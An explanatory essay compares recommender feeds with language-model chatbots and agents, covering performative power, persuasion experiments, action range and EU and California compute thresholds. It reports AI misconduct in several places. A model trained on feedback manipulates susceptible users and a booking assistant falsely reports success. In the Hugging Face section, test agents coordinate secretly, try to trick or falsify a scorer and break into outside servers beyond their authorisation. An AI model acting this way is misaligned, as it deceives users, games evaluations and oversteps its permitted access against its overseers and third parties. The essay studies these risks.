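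An example with invented numbers shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose good advice gets a thumbs-up from 80% of ordinary users but only 20% of susceptible ones, while harmful encouragement gets one from 10% of ordinary users and 90% of susceptible ones. If 2% of users are susceptible, giving everyone good advice produces an approval rate of 78.8%, and giving everyone encouragement produces 11.6%. Giving encouragement only to susceptible users, and good advice to everyone else, raises approval to 80.2%. The harm would be easy to miss because the average hardly changes. In the experiment with 2% susceptible users, the trained model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity were no worse than before training.

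Those conversations lasted only one turn, so the model was exploiting a weakness that users already had. In a setting closer to the two-state example, simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, then decided and rated the rest of the conversation. Users who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings, so the model learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic. They also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training was so unstable that these produced little more harm than horizons of one or two steps.

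The countermeasures worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings. But in one setting, a booking assistant stopped falsely telling users that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk them out of booking.

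The experiments had no real users, but Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people about factual and programming questions. The GPT-4o episode also showed that real users' ratings can encourage flattery, though flattering users in general is different from singling out susceptible ones. Williams and colleagues argue that paid raters are harder to exploit individually because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. Recommenders do have information about their users, as do chatbots with memory.

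## How much do these systems change what people do and think?

A recommender that would gain from changing its users still has to be able to change them. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a way to measure that ability. Performative power is the largest average change in people's behaviour that a platform could cause by changing its algorithm:

P = max over f of (1/n) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

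Here n is the number of users, and z(u) is what user u does under the current algorithm, such as the minutes they spend watching political videos. The term z_f(u) is what the same user would do under an alternative algorithm f. The function dist measures the gap between the two, E averages over chance, and Σ adds up over all users. P is the value for the available algorithm that would change users' behavior the most.

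Suppose an alternative algorithm would lead half of a platform's users to watch ten more minutes of political video a day, and the other half to watch ten fewer. Average viewing would stay the same, so a simple A/B test would show no effect. Performative power counts the size of each user's change regardless of direction, so it would be at least ten minutes. It could be higher, because another algorithm might have a larger effect. Researchers can therefore get a lower bound by measuring the effect of any single change, without knowing the platform's goals or its competitors.

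The result depends on which algorithms count as available to the platform. A platform that could show everyone a blank page would have power over all the time people spend on it, which isn't very informative. The measure is more useful if it covers only changes a company might plausibly make.

In a simple theoretical model, Hardt and colleagues found that a monopoly has the most performative power if it can personalize its decisions. Two companies that offer perfect substitutes can have none, because users can switch. They also proved that a platform with little performative power does almost as well by predicting what people already want as by steering them, even if its training rewards steering.

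### Moving a search result down one place

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured this kind of power in web search. An antitrust case prompted the experiment. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results.

The researchers gave 85 people a browser extension that, for each search, randomly left the page alone, swapped two of the top three results, or hid advertisements and shopping boxes. Over five months, the extension recorded 56,971 clicks, almost 99% of them on Google.

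Google's first result got 43% of clicks in its usual place. When the extension moved it down one place, its share fell to 24%, a relative drop of 44%. Moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 percentage points, so Google's performative power over clicks on that result is at least that large. Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average, although Google's own first choice got more clicks in that position than the others.

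The effect was larger when Google also placed advertisements and shopping boxes on the page. Adding these and moving the first result down one place cut that result's clicks by 66%. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use this figure in a thought experiment about a price-comparison site. The site gets 80% of its visitors from Google, and 70% of those visitors come while it ranks among the top two results. They assume the effect is a fifth smaller for the second result and apply the smaller figure to both. Google could then redirect about 30% of the site's traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66).

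The participants were volunteers whom the researchers contacted personally, but the European Commission had found a similar effect for a two-place drop in the United Kingdom. The experiment is strong evidence that ranking steers attention. Clicks are easy to change, though, because someone looking for a recipe may be equally happy with either of the top two results. The extension also didn't record whether people bought different things or changed their minds.

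### What platforms' own tests measure

The A/B gains mentioned earlier are much smaller. OneRec increased time spent in Kuaishou's two apps by 0.54% and 1.24%, Meta's HSTU increased the main type of engagement by 12.4%, and GEM increased advertising conversions on Instagram by 5%. OneRec and HSTU were compared with each company's previous system, and GEM presumably was too.

These percentages aren't comparable. For someone who spends an hour a day in an app, 0.54% is 19 seconds, which adds up to 2.2 million hours a day across 400 million such people. A 12.4% rise in likes could take less time per person, since a like takes a second. Some of GEM's extra conversions may also be purchases that would have happened anyway, because a better model is better at finding people who are about to buy.

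All of these tests compare a new system with one that the company had already optimized for years, so they leave out most of the recommender's total effect. Suppose people spend 30 minutes a day on an unpersonalized feed, and the company then launches 40 improvements that each add 1%. People now spend almost 45 minutes a day in the app, a total gain of 49%, but the latest test shows a gain of only 1%. Adding up past tests can overstate the total, because two changes may work in the same way and produce a smaller gain together than the sum of their separate gains.

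A better comparison is with a feed that has no ranking algorithm. During the 2020 US presidential election, researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months, and those users spent much less time on both platforms (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). In a related experiment, removing every reshared post from people's Facebook feeds cut their time there by about 5%, nearly ten times OneRec's gain on Kuaishou's main app.

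Some of the lost time went to competitors. People with chronological feeds spent an extra 2.2 hours on TikTok and 5.6 hours on YouTube over the study, or about five minutes a day combined. The algorithm therefore had a smaller effect on total screen time than on time spent in Meta's apps.

Even a chronological feed is partly a product of the algorithm, because people may follow accounts that the algorithm once recommended. It is also a poor model of what a platform would build without the algorithm. It mixes posts from every page, group and friend, with no penalty for accounts that post constantly, as a commentary in Tech Policy Press points out. Part of the drop in time spent may have happened because this particular feed was bad, and a simple ranking without personalization might have kept more people.

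### The 2020 election experiments

The chronological feed also changed what people saw. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. Posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of the feed, and posts from the other side from 20.7% to 18.7%.

None of this had a significant effect on polarization, knowledge of the election or political participation. In other experiments from the same project, removing reshared posts had no detectable effect on polarization, and cutting posts from like-minded sources by about a third for three months had no measurable effect on eight attitudes that the researchers had chosen in advance. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes another test during the same election, with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram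 users. Removing political advertisements from some users' feeds for six weeks had no detectable effect on their knowledge, polarization, opinion of the candidates or turnout.

The simplest explanation is that politics made up little of what people saw on Facebook, and that a presidential campaign reaches them in many other ways. The researchers also cautioned against generalizing from the chronological feed, because three months may be too short for attitudes to change. Participants' friends also still had ranked feeds, so the algorithm still influenced which posts those friends shared.

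Other critics questioned the comparison itself. According to University College Dublin, Bagchi, Grabowicz and their co-authors point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its news feed from around the start of November 2020 to make untrustworthy news less visible. They estimate that these changes cut views of misinformation by at least 24%. For part of the study, researchers were therefore comparing the chronological feed with an algorithm that showed less misinformation than usual.

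If the emergency changes had cut untrustworthy content by 24% throughout the experiment, a chronological feed with two-thirds more of it than the altered algorithmic feed would have had only roughly 27% more than the normal algorithmic feed (1.67 × 0.76 ≈ 1.27). The critique therefore weakens the finding that chronological feeds contain more untrustworthy content, but doesn't reverse it. It also makes the results on attitudes weaker evidence about Facebook's ordinary algorithm.

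Meta helped design the studies. The project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, called them rigorous but said that Meta's influence over the agenda had reduced the researchers' independence. Participation was also very selective, with only 1.3% of the people who saw an invitation to the reshares experiment agreeing to take part.

### Switching X's algorithm on

The Meta experiments took the algorithm away from people who had used it for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both turning the algorithm off and turning it on. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between its ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers recruited American users, asked which feed they already used, and paid them to use a randomly assigned one for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, about 1,200 had started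 with the chronological feed.

For those 1,200, switching the algorithm on moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, which would take someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. People with the algorithm were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. They also scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on an index of engagement with X.

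Switching the algorithm off moved the same index of political views by only 0.02 standard deviations, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, even though this part of the experiment had three times as many people as the other.

A likely reason is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. Conservative posts were 20% more common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and posts by political activists were 27% more common. Users who switched to the ranked feed started following more conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who never switched. Anyone who then turned the algorithm off would have kept seeing those accounts.

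This asymmetry makes it harder to conclude from the Meta experiments that ranking has no political effect. If most of the effect happens when people first use an algorithm, removing it years later may not undo the change. However, Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out that people who had chosen a chronological feed differed from everyone else in ways that made them respond differently.

The size of the effect is uncertain too, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. With so few people, the experiment had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 0.12 or larger, and studies like that tend to overestimate the effects they do find. Republicans and independents accounted for most of the change, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

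X's 2023 algorithm didn't affect which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side. But platforms can change that dislike if they target it. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2025 *Science* study that used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in people's X feeds. This changed how people felt about the opposing party. X's performative power over political hostility therefore seems to be greater than the effect of its 2023 algorithm.

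### Persuasion in a single conversation

Language models can change opinions much more when they are used to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared several models with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and then rated their agreement again.

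Conversations with the models moved people by about 14 points more than a chat about something non-political. The human persuaders did worse, even with cash prizes and time to prepare:

| Persuader | Average shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
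| Language models | about 14 |

The models' advantage came mostly from how much they wrote. They replied in less than a second with almost 300 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. A model limited to human speed and length did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims.

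The fourth experiment measured behavior by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about the charity Save the Children. Talking to a language model raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat. Professional canvassers from a firm that had run fundraising for the same charity raised it by less than seven pence.

Both effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people from the first three experiments after five to ten months. Among those who replied, the models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants got another chance to give, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect.

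*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found that language models persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did, in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. Such advertisements are a fairly weak comparison, since removing political advertisements from Facebook and Instagram in 2020 had no detectable effect.

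### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a chosen topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that had to wait for an opportunity to persuade.

The researchers built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the ordinary version. For the next eight weeks, the researchers paid them to have at least ten conversations a week. During this period, they secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. At the end, some of the people who had used the ordinary chatbot had one openly persuasive conversation about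 the same policy.

The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. If the policy had been on a ballot, support would have shifted by an estimated 1 percentage point after the covert arguments and 21 after the open conversation. The 1-point estimate has a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so it is compatible with no effect.

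The chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It mentioned the topic in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered it. The researchers had expected nearly everyone to see it, but only a third had after five weeks, so they added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggestions for economic topics to the home page.

Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. Adjusting for people who never received the argument raises the estimate to 0.068, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A passing mention also contains much less argument. The covert sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

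Some of the effect had probably also faded. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, while people in the covert group might have last seen an argument weeks earlier. Among people who had had an opening for the topic in the final 24 hours, the estimated effect was 0.099. These people may have differed from the others, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that tried harder to persuade users might therefore lose customers, although the covert group used the chatbot about as much as the other participants did while researchers were paying them.

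### Feeds and chatbots on a common scale

Standard deviations allow a rough comparison of these effects. The last column shows where each effect would move someone who started in the middle of the range of opinion.

| Change | People in the analysis | Exposure | Shift (standard deviations) | New percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's algorithm switched on | about 1,200 | 7 weeks | 0.12 | 55th |
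| X's algorithm switched off | about 3,800 | 7 weeks | 0.02 (not significant) | 51st |
| Covert chatbot persuasion | 2,566 | 8 weeks | 0.034 | 51st |
| Open chatbot persuasion | 1,406 | one conversation | 0.36 | 64th |

One open conversation with a chatbot changed people's views far more than one post on X did. If X users saw 100 posts a day for seven weeks, switching the algorithm on changed their views by about 0.000024 standard deviations per post. On that assumption, one conversation had as much effect as roughly 15,000 posts. This comparison overstates the chatbot's advantage, because a conversation takes much longer to read than a post and most posts have nothing to do with politics.

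The order can change when we count the people reached. Suppose a feed and a chatbot each have 100 million users. A feed that moves all of them by 0.12 produces a total shift of 12 million (100 million × 0.12), and covert persuasion by the chatbot produces 3.4 million. Open persuasion would match the feed if 33 million people each had one such conversation.

That may be hard to achieve, because users generally have to raise a subject with a chatbot, while a feed can show it to them unprompted. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that elections and voting came up in 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. At that rate, 100 million people having ten conversations a week would have about 40 million such conversations in eight weeks. But many of these would probably be with people who follow politics closely, whose opinions are the hardest to change.

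Feeds also have an advantage in duration, because people open them every day and each visit can renew the effect. In the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, only about 15% of the models' effect on opinion remained after several months. If the 0.36 from the open conversation faded by the same proportion, about 0.05 would be left, not much more than the covert group showed at the end of its eight weeks. Gauthier and colleagues didn't measure how long the shift in opinion lasted after their experiment, although the newly followed accounts would keep supplying similar posts.

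These totals are reliable only if the shifts are comparable. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few people have firm opinions about it, while the X experiment covered prominent political disputes. X's algorithm also moved people to the right on average, whereas the chatbot's arguments lowered support for basic income among its supporters and raised it among its opponents. Those opposing changes would largely cancel out in a national poll, but performative power would count both.

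X's ranking system also changed opinions as a side effect of selecting engaging posts, whereas the chatbots in these experiments were instructed to persuade. A platform that deliberately ranked posts to change opinions might have a larger effect than X did in 2023, and an ordinary chatbot without such instructions would probably have a smaller effect than those tested.

### Why slow and society-wide effects are hard to detect

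An effect can be too small to detect in two months and still be large after several years. Given its margin of error, the covert persuasion experiment would usually have missed a shift of 0.02 standard deviations. If a shift of that size happened every two months and kept adding up, it would reach 0.12 after a year and 0.6 after five. Velez and colleagues saw no sign of growth in their weekly surveys, and if each month's effect faded quickly, the total would level off. But we can't tell from eight weeks of data whether the effect would keep growing or level off over five years.

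Effects on a whole society are hard to detect for another reason, which would remain even in longer experiments. These studies compare randomly assigned individuals, so anything that affects both groups equally doesn't show up in the result. Suppose engagement ranking encourages politicians to write angrier posts, which lowers everyone's trust in the other party by five points, and using a ranked feed lowers a person's own trust by one more point. An experiment that switches some people to a chronological feed would measure only the one-point effect, because the angrier posts lower trust equally in both groups.

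Hardt and colleagues' definition can cover this kind of influence, because the people in the formula can be creators instead of viewers. A platform that starts to reward longer videos may change what creators make, and then everyone, including the control group, sees longer videos. Measuring this effect would require an experiment on creators, or one that changed the algorithm for entire communities.

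Society-wide effects can also be smaller than individual ones. If two rival campaigns used equally persuasive chatbots, each chatbot might move the people it talked to by several points while the election result stayed the same.

Comparisons with a control group also miss any influence that both groups receive. In the covert persuasion experiment, the control groups used an unmodified chatbot, which was also shaped by its developers' training choices. If such chatbots gradually give all their users similar opinions about the economy, the experiment would not detect it. A/B tests that compare a new recommender with the old one have the same limitation.

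## Does the range of possible actions matter more than the pressure?

A news feed can only show people things that already exist on the platform. However hard X trains its ranking model, the model only outputs predictions about posts, and the worst it can do directly is put the wrong ones at the top. A language-model agent, which operates tools over many steps, can write and run programs, send emails or spend money. Two systems under equal optimization pressure can therefore reach very different outcomes, and training compute, feedback and bits of selection don't capture this difference.

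Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, calls the set of actions an agent can take its action space. A language model without tools can only recommend shares, while the same model with a trading tool can buy them. Stein argues that the model determines the strength of the tendency to misbehave, and the tools determine whether that tendency leads to harmful actions.

Suppose a system tries 512 candidates and keeps the one with the longest recorded watch time. If the candidates are videos, none of them can alter the platform's records. If they are programs, and one program in 200 tampers with the records, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the 512 does so. That program would probably be kept, because a forged watch time can be longer than any real one. Both searches apply 9 bits of selection. Searching a million videos would apply about 20 bits and still couldn't produce any tampering.

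One way to put a number on an agent's range comes from Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. Empowerment measures how much an agent's choice of action affects what happens later:

empowerment = average of log [P(future state | current state, action) / P(future state | current state)]

If every action leads to the same future, the ratio is 1 and empowerment is zero. If an agent chooses evenly among eight actions with eight different results, its empowerment is 3 bits. In one test, a language model moved around a small grid. When immovable boxes shut it into two squares, its empowerment was very low. An open route raised the figure, and boxes that the model could push raised it further. But the measure depends on how many different futures an agent can bring about, not on how much they matter, so renaming a file could count for as much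 as deleting a hospital's records.

The range of actions agents can take has been growing quickly. Stein tracked 177,436 public tools for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. The share of use that went to tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65%, mainly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Stein estimated use from downloads, which don't show whether an agent ever used the tool. Most of these tools support medium-stakes work such as editing files, though tools for financial transactions are spreading fast.

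### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw provided no way to reach the flag. One agent with an impossible task noticed that it shared a store of software packages with other agents and found a way to leave messages there. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, posting more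 than 70,000 messages and files.

According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by one of the investigators, the agents found a way to produce the flag for any task within four hours. They could have submitted these flags and passed, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject flags obtained by cheating. Hundreds of agents therefore tried to find out how the scorer worked, trick it, or falsify the records it might read. One agent coordinated much of this work and, while active, gave out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board.

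On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet. The next day, the agents took less than 12 hours to go from reading files on a Hugging Face server to running their own code there. About 700 agents took part. They ran code on 41 production servers and gained full control of at least one machine, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which cites OpenAI's technical report.

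To find out why agents joined, METR used AI to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
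| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason for about 60% of them, and solutions or other agents' records were the main reason for roughly 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. They found that agents often recognized the attack as outside their task. One agent's reasoning included the sentence "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR took no payment, but OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report.

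The agents pursued a proxy, a test score, and exploited what they took to be its weaknesses. Kuaishou's OneRec did something similar when it learned to produce valid outputs only where engineers were checking. The only damage was that its other outputs often matched no video. The agents could run code and reach the internet, so they got into another company's servers.

Action range doesn't explain the whole incident, though. Tens of thousands of agents took the test, and the ones that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. OpenAI also described the model behind most of the activity as unusually persistent. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes that model as an internal prototype that the company didn't intend to release. Greenblatt estimates that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Without knowing how many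 agents ran on each model, we can't tell how much of that difference came from persistence.

The incident also shows that a list of tools can understate an agent's abilities. OpenAI gave its agents a way to install software, and they used it to communicate.

### Acting through other people

People who worry more about recommenders can reply that a list of posts is a powerful output when billions of people read it and respond. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) call an environment "mediated" if a system can affect the outside world only through people, which describes a feed well. They rate a system's efficacy from 0 to 5, based on how much control it has and what kind of environment it works in. Intermediate control in a mediated environment gets a 3, the same as limited control over physical objects.

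Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's rating would be the same for a feed with a thousand users as for one with three billion. They call it initial guidance and suggest that it may need to include scale, speed and reversibility. Of these, scale would most strengthen the case for recommenders.

Recommenders also act through creators, since a ranking model that can't write an angry post can still reward people for writing one. Internal documents leaked in 2021 indicated that a 2018 change to Facebook's ranking had favoured divisive posts, which gave politicians a reason to produce more of them. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) cites a study in which people who got positive feedback for expressing moral outrage became more likely to express it again. That study measured what people wrote, which may differ from how angry they felt.

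None of this requires the recommender to plan. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) lists four features that make a system more agentic: direct impact, long-term planning, pursuit of a goal, and underspecification, meaning that its designers set a goal without stating how to reach it. A myopic feed has little direct impact and does not plan. It can still be underspecified, because engineers set more watch time as the goal and use training to find which videos produce it.

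*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) goes further and attributes polarization, mental health problems and loss of trust to the gap between predicting people's behaviour and serving their goals. The surveys of Twitter users showed that this gap exists, but the claim about its consequences is stronger than the evidence, since the 2020 election experiments found no significant effect on polarization.

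### Sudden harm and gradual harm

Each argument is more convincing for some kinds of harm than for others. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes decisive risks, in which a very powerful system causes a sudden catastrophe, from accumulative risks, in which smaller harms compound over time. The distinction is also useful for harms far short of catastrophe.

The range of possible actions matters most for sudden harm. At Hugging Face, no person had to agree to any step of the attack. A feed, by contrast, can cause damage only if people act on what they see, and they can refuse. Stein cites incidents in which agents mistakenly deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. Doubling a ranking model's training compute would not let it cause such incidents, because it would still have no access to a database.

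Exceptions occur when people are already prepared to do serious harm. United Nations investigators concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people spreading hatred in Myanmar, where the army was attacking the Rohingya minority. The effect of Facebook's ranking is hard to separate from the effect of simply having a social network.

For gradual harm, the number of people a system reaches can matter more than its range of actions. Li, Jiang and Liu think such harm gets too little attention because it involves no single dramatic event, has many other possible causes, and is hard to measure. Averages can also hide it. In a study of adolescents they cite, social media use was associated with better moods for some, worse for others, and little or no difference for the rest. A break-in is easier to recognize and stop, and Hugging Face had locked the agents out by July 13.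 But because gradual harm is hard to measure, it is also easy to overstate.

Chatbots and agents could also cause gradual harm. Li, Jiang and Liu give the hypothetical example of someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer might be sympathetic and reasonable, but months of them could make it harder for the person to consider other explanations. Stein also points out that a fault in one widely used model affects every agent built on it.

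The range of actions a system can take mostly limits how much harm a single failure can do, while the number of people it reaches limits how much harm small, repeated failures can add up to. Optimization pressure makes both kinds of failure more likely when the proxy is poor. More pressure alone won't enable a recommender to break into a server, but one with many users and a poor proxy can gradually do a lot of harm with the abilities it already has.

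### Recommenders that can write

That limit holds only while recommenders do nothing but choose from a catalogue. Several companies now build them from language models, which can do more. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking system at Netflix that reads a person's viewing history as ordinary text. Language models sometimes recommend titles Netflix doesn't have, so the engineers added a final layer that can score only titles in the catalogue. The underlying model can generate text, but Netflix doesn't use that ability when it serves recommendations.

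The new action GenRec makes possible is steering by written instruction, so engineers could ask for a different kind of recommendation instead of building another model. Netflix started with a general-purpose model but deliberately restricted what it could output, and viewers still get titles from the same catalogue. In a four-week test on about 10% of Netflix's traffic, GenRec raised the company's core metric by 0.006% over the existing system, with about a fortieth as many labelled examples in its final stage of training.

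Kuaishou has released models with a wider range of possible actions. *OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes versions with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters, built on the openly available Qwen language models. Their vocabulary includes ordinary text and tokens that identify videos, advertisements and products, so they can output either. A person can ask for "something relaxing", and the model can explain in writing why a particular video suits them.

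The original OneRec could only pick a video, while this one can also give reasons to watch it. The report uses these explanations as a test task, and another language model grades them. If a company instead rewarded the models when their explanations led to clicks, training would favour whichever wording got people to watch. The models also keep some of Qwen's ability to write code, but they would need a tool to run it. Connecting one would expand their range of possible actions far more than further training on clicks would.

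### Content made to order

Feeds of AI-generated videos remove another limit, since the catalogue is no longer restricted to what people have filmed. In September 2025, Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos, and OpenAI released Sora, an app with a similar feed. Users could add a realistic video by typing a description. The ranking system still chose among finished videos, so its range of possible actions hadn't changed much.

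The range of possible actions would be much larger if a platform generated a video for one viewer, based on predictions of what that person would watch. Picking the best of a billion existing videos amounts to at most 30 bits of selection. A generator can exceed that limit, since even a 500-token piece of text has around 2¹⁵⁰⁰ plausible versions at three bits per token. Li, Jiang and Liu hypothesize that generation could create a tighter feedback loop than ranking, because a system can rewrite a message in response to someone's latest objection. Nobody has measured the difference in a deployed feed.

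In early 2024, Meta tested a language model trained to write advertising text, with a reward based on past click rates. Over ten weeks, with about 35,000 advertisers, the click-through rate was 6.7% higher than with a model trained to imitate well-written advertisements. Advertisers still decided which suggestions to use. A system like GEM helps choose which advertisement to show, but this model also helped write the text, so feedback from clicks shaped the message itself.

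### Chatbots with advertising and retention goals

Chatbots are taking on some of the goals of recommenders. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026. This added a new action, selecting an advertisement to suit what someone has just explained in their own words. OpenAI said it would keep advertisements separate from ChatGPT's answers and that they would not influence those answers. Without that separation, a chatbot could recommend a sponsor's product as part of its advice. It could also ask questions to learn more about what a person might buy, which a feed can't do by ranking posts.

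OpenAI also wrote in August 2025 that it pays attention to whether people return to ChatGPT daily, weekly or monthly, because it sees this as a sign that the product is useful. Tracking return visits is different from training a model to increase them, but if the figures influence which version the company releases, they can select for behaviour that brings people back, as A/B tests do for recommenders.

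A chatbot has more ways to keep people coming back than a feed does. Kuaishou's retention system can only choose which videos to show. A chatbot with memory could bring up a worry that someone mentioned last week, end every answer with a question, or flatter the person, as GPT-4o did after OpenAI added users' ratings to its training.

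## Which measures would support a comparison for risk assessment?

European regulators apply their strictest rules to language models based mainly on training compute, and to feeds based on number of users. Neither measure was designed for comparing language models with feeds.

### What compute thresholds cover

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* gives the current wording, including the amendments of July 2026. The law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" and belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

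According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. If the Commission disagrees, the developer must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

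California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold ten times higher. It applies to foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Meta's GEM probably exceeds the European threshold several times over in a year, and under the highest assumptions it would exceed California's too. But both thresholds apply only to general-purpose models. In California, a foundation model must be designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's test is whether a model took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. GEM estimates how likely people are to respond to advertisements, and OneRec outputs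 video identifiers. The law firm Freshfields notes that even a model that meets the Commission's test is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech.

Recommenders built from language models could fall on the other side of this line. Kuaishou's OpenOneRec models can write text. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training a model with 8 billion parameters passes 10²³ FLOP after about 2 trillion tokens. Reaching the systemic-risk threshold would take 100 times as much training compute.

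### Arguments about compute, and training that never ends

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), arguing that more compute usually means more capability among general-purpose models. A developer can estimate a model's compute before training starts, and outsiders can check the figure, for example against the number of chips. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as a first filter to pick out models for closer testing, because it is too crude to determine which precautions a developer should take.

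Sara Hooker is more sceptical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models often outperform much larger ones from a few years earlier, and techniques applied after training can improve a model with little extra compute. Hooker recommends adjusting thresholds as the field changes and using an index that combines compute with other indicators of risk.

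The European threshold has aged much as Hooker's argument would suggest. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described it as a relic of 2023 that tens of models would soon pass. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher figure to spare their own companies, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission listed a review among its priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), but the July text still sets it at 10²⁵. Heim and Koessler would probably see this as a reason to update the threshold rather than abandon it.

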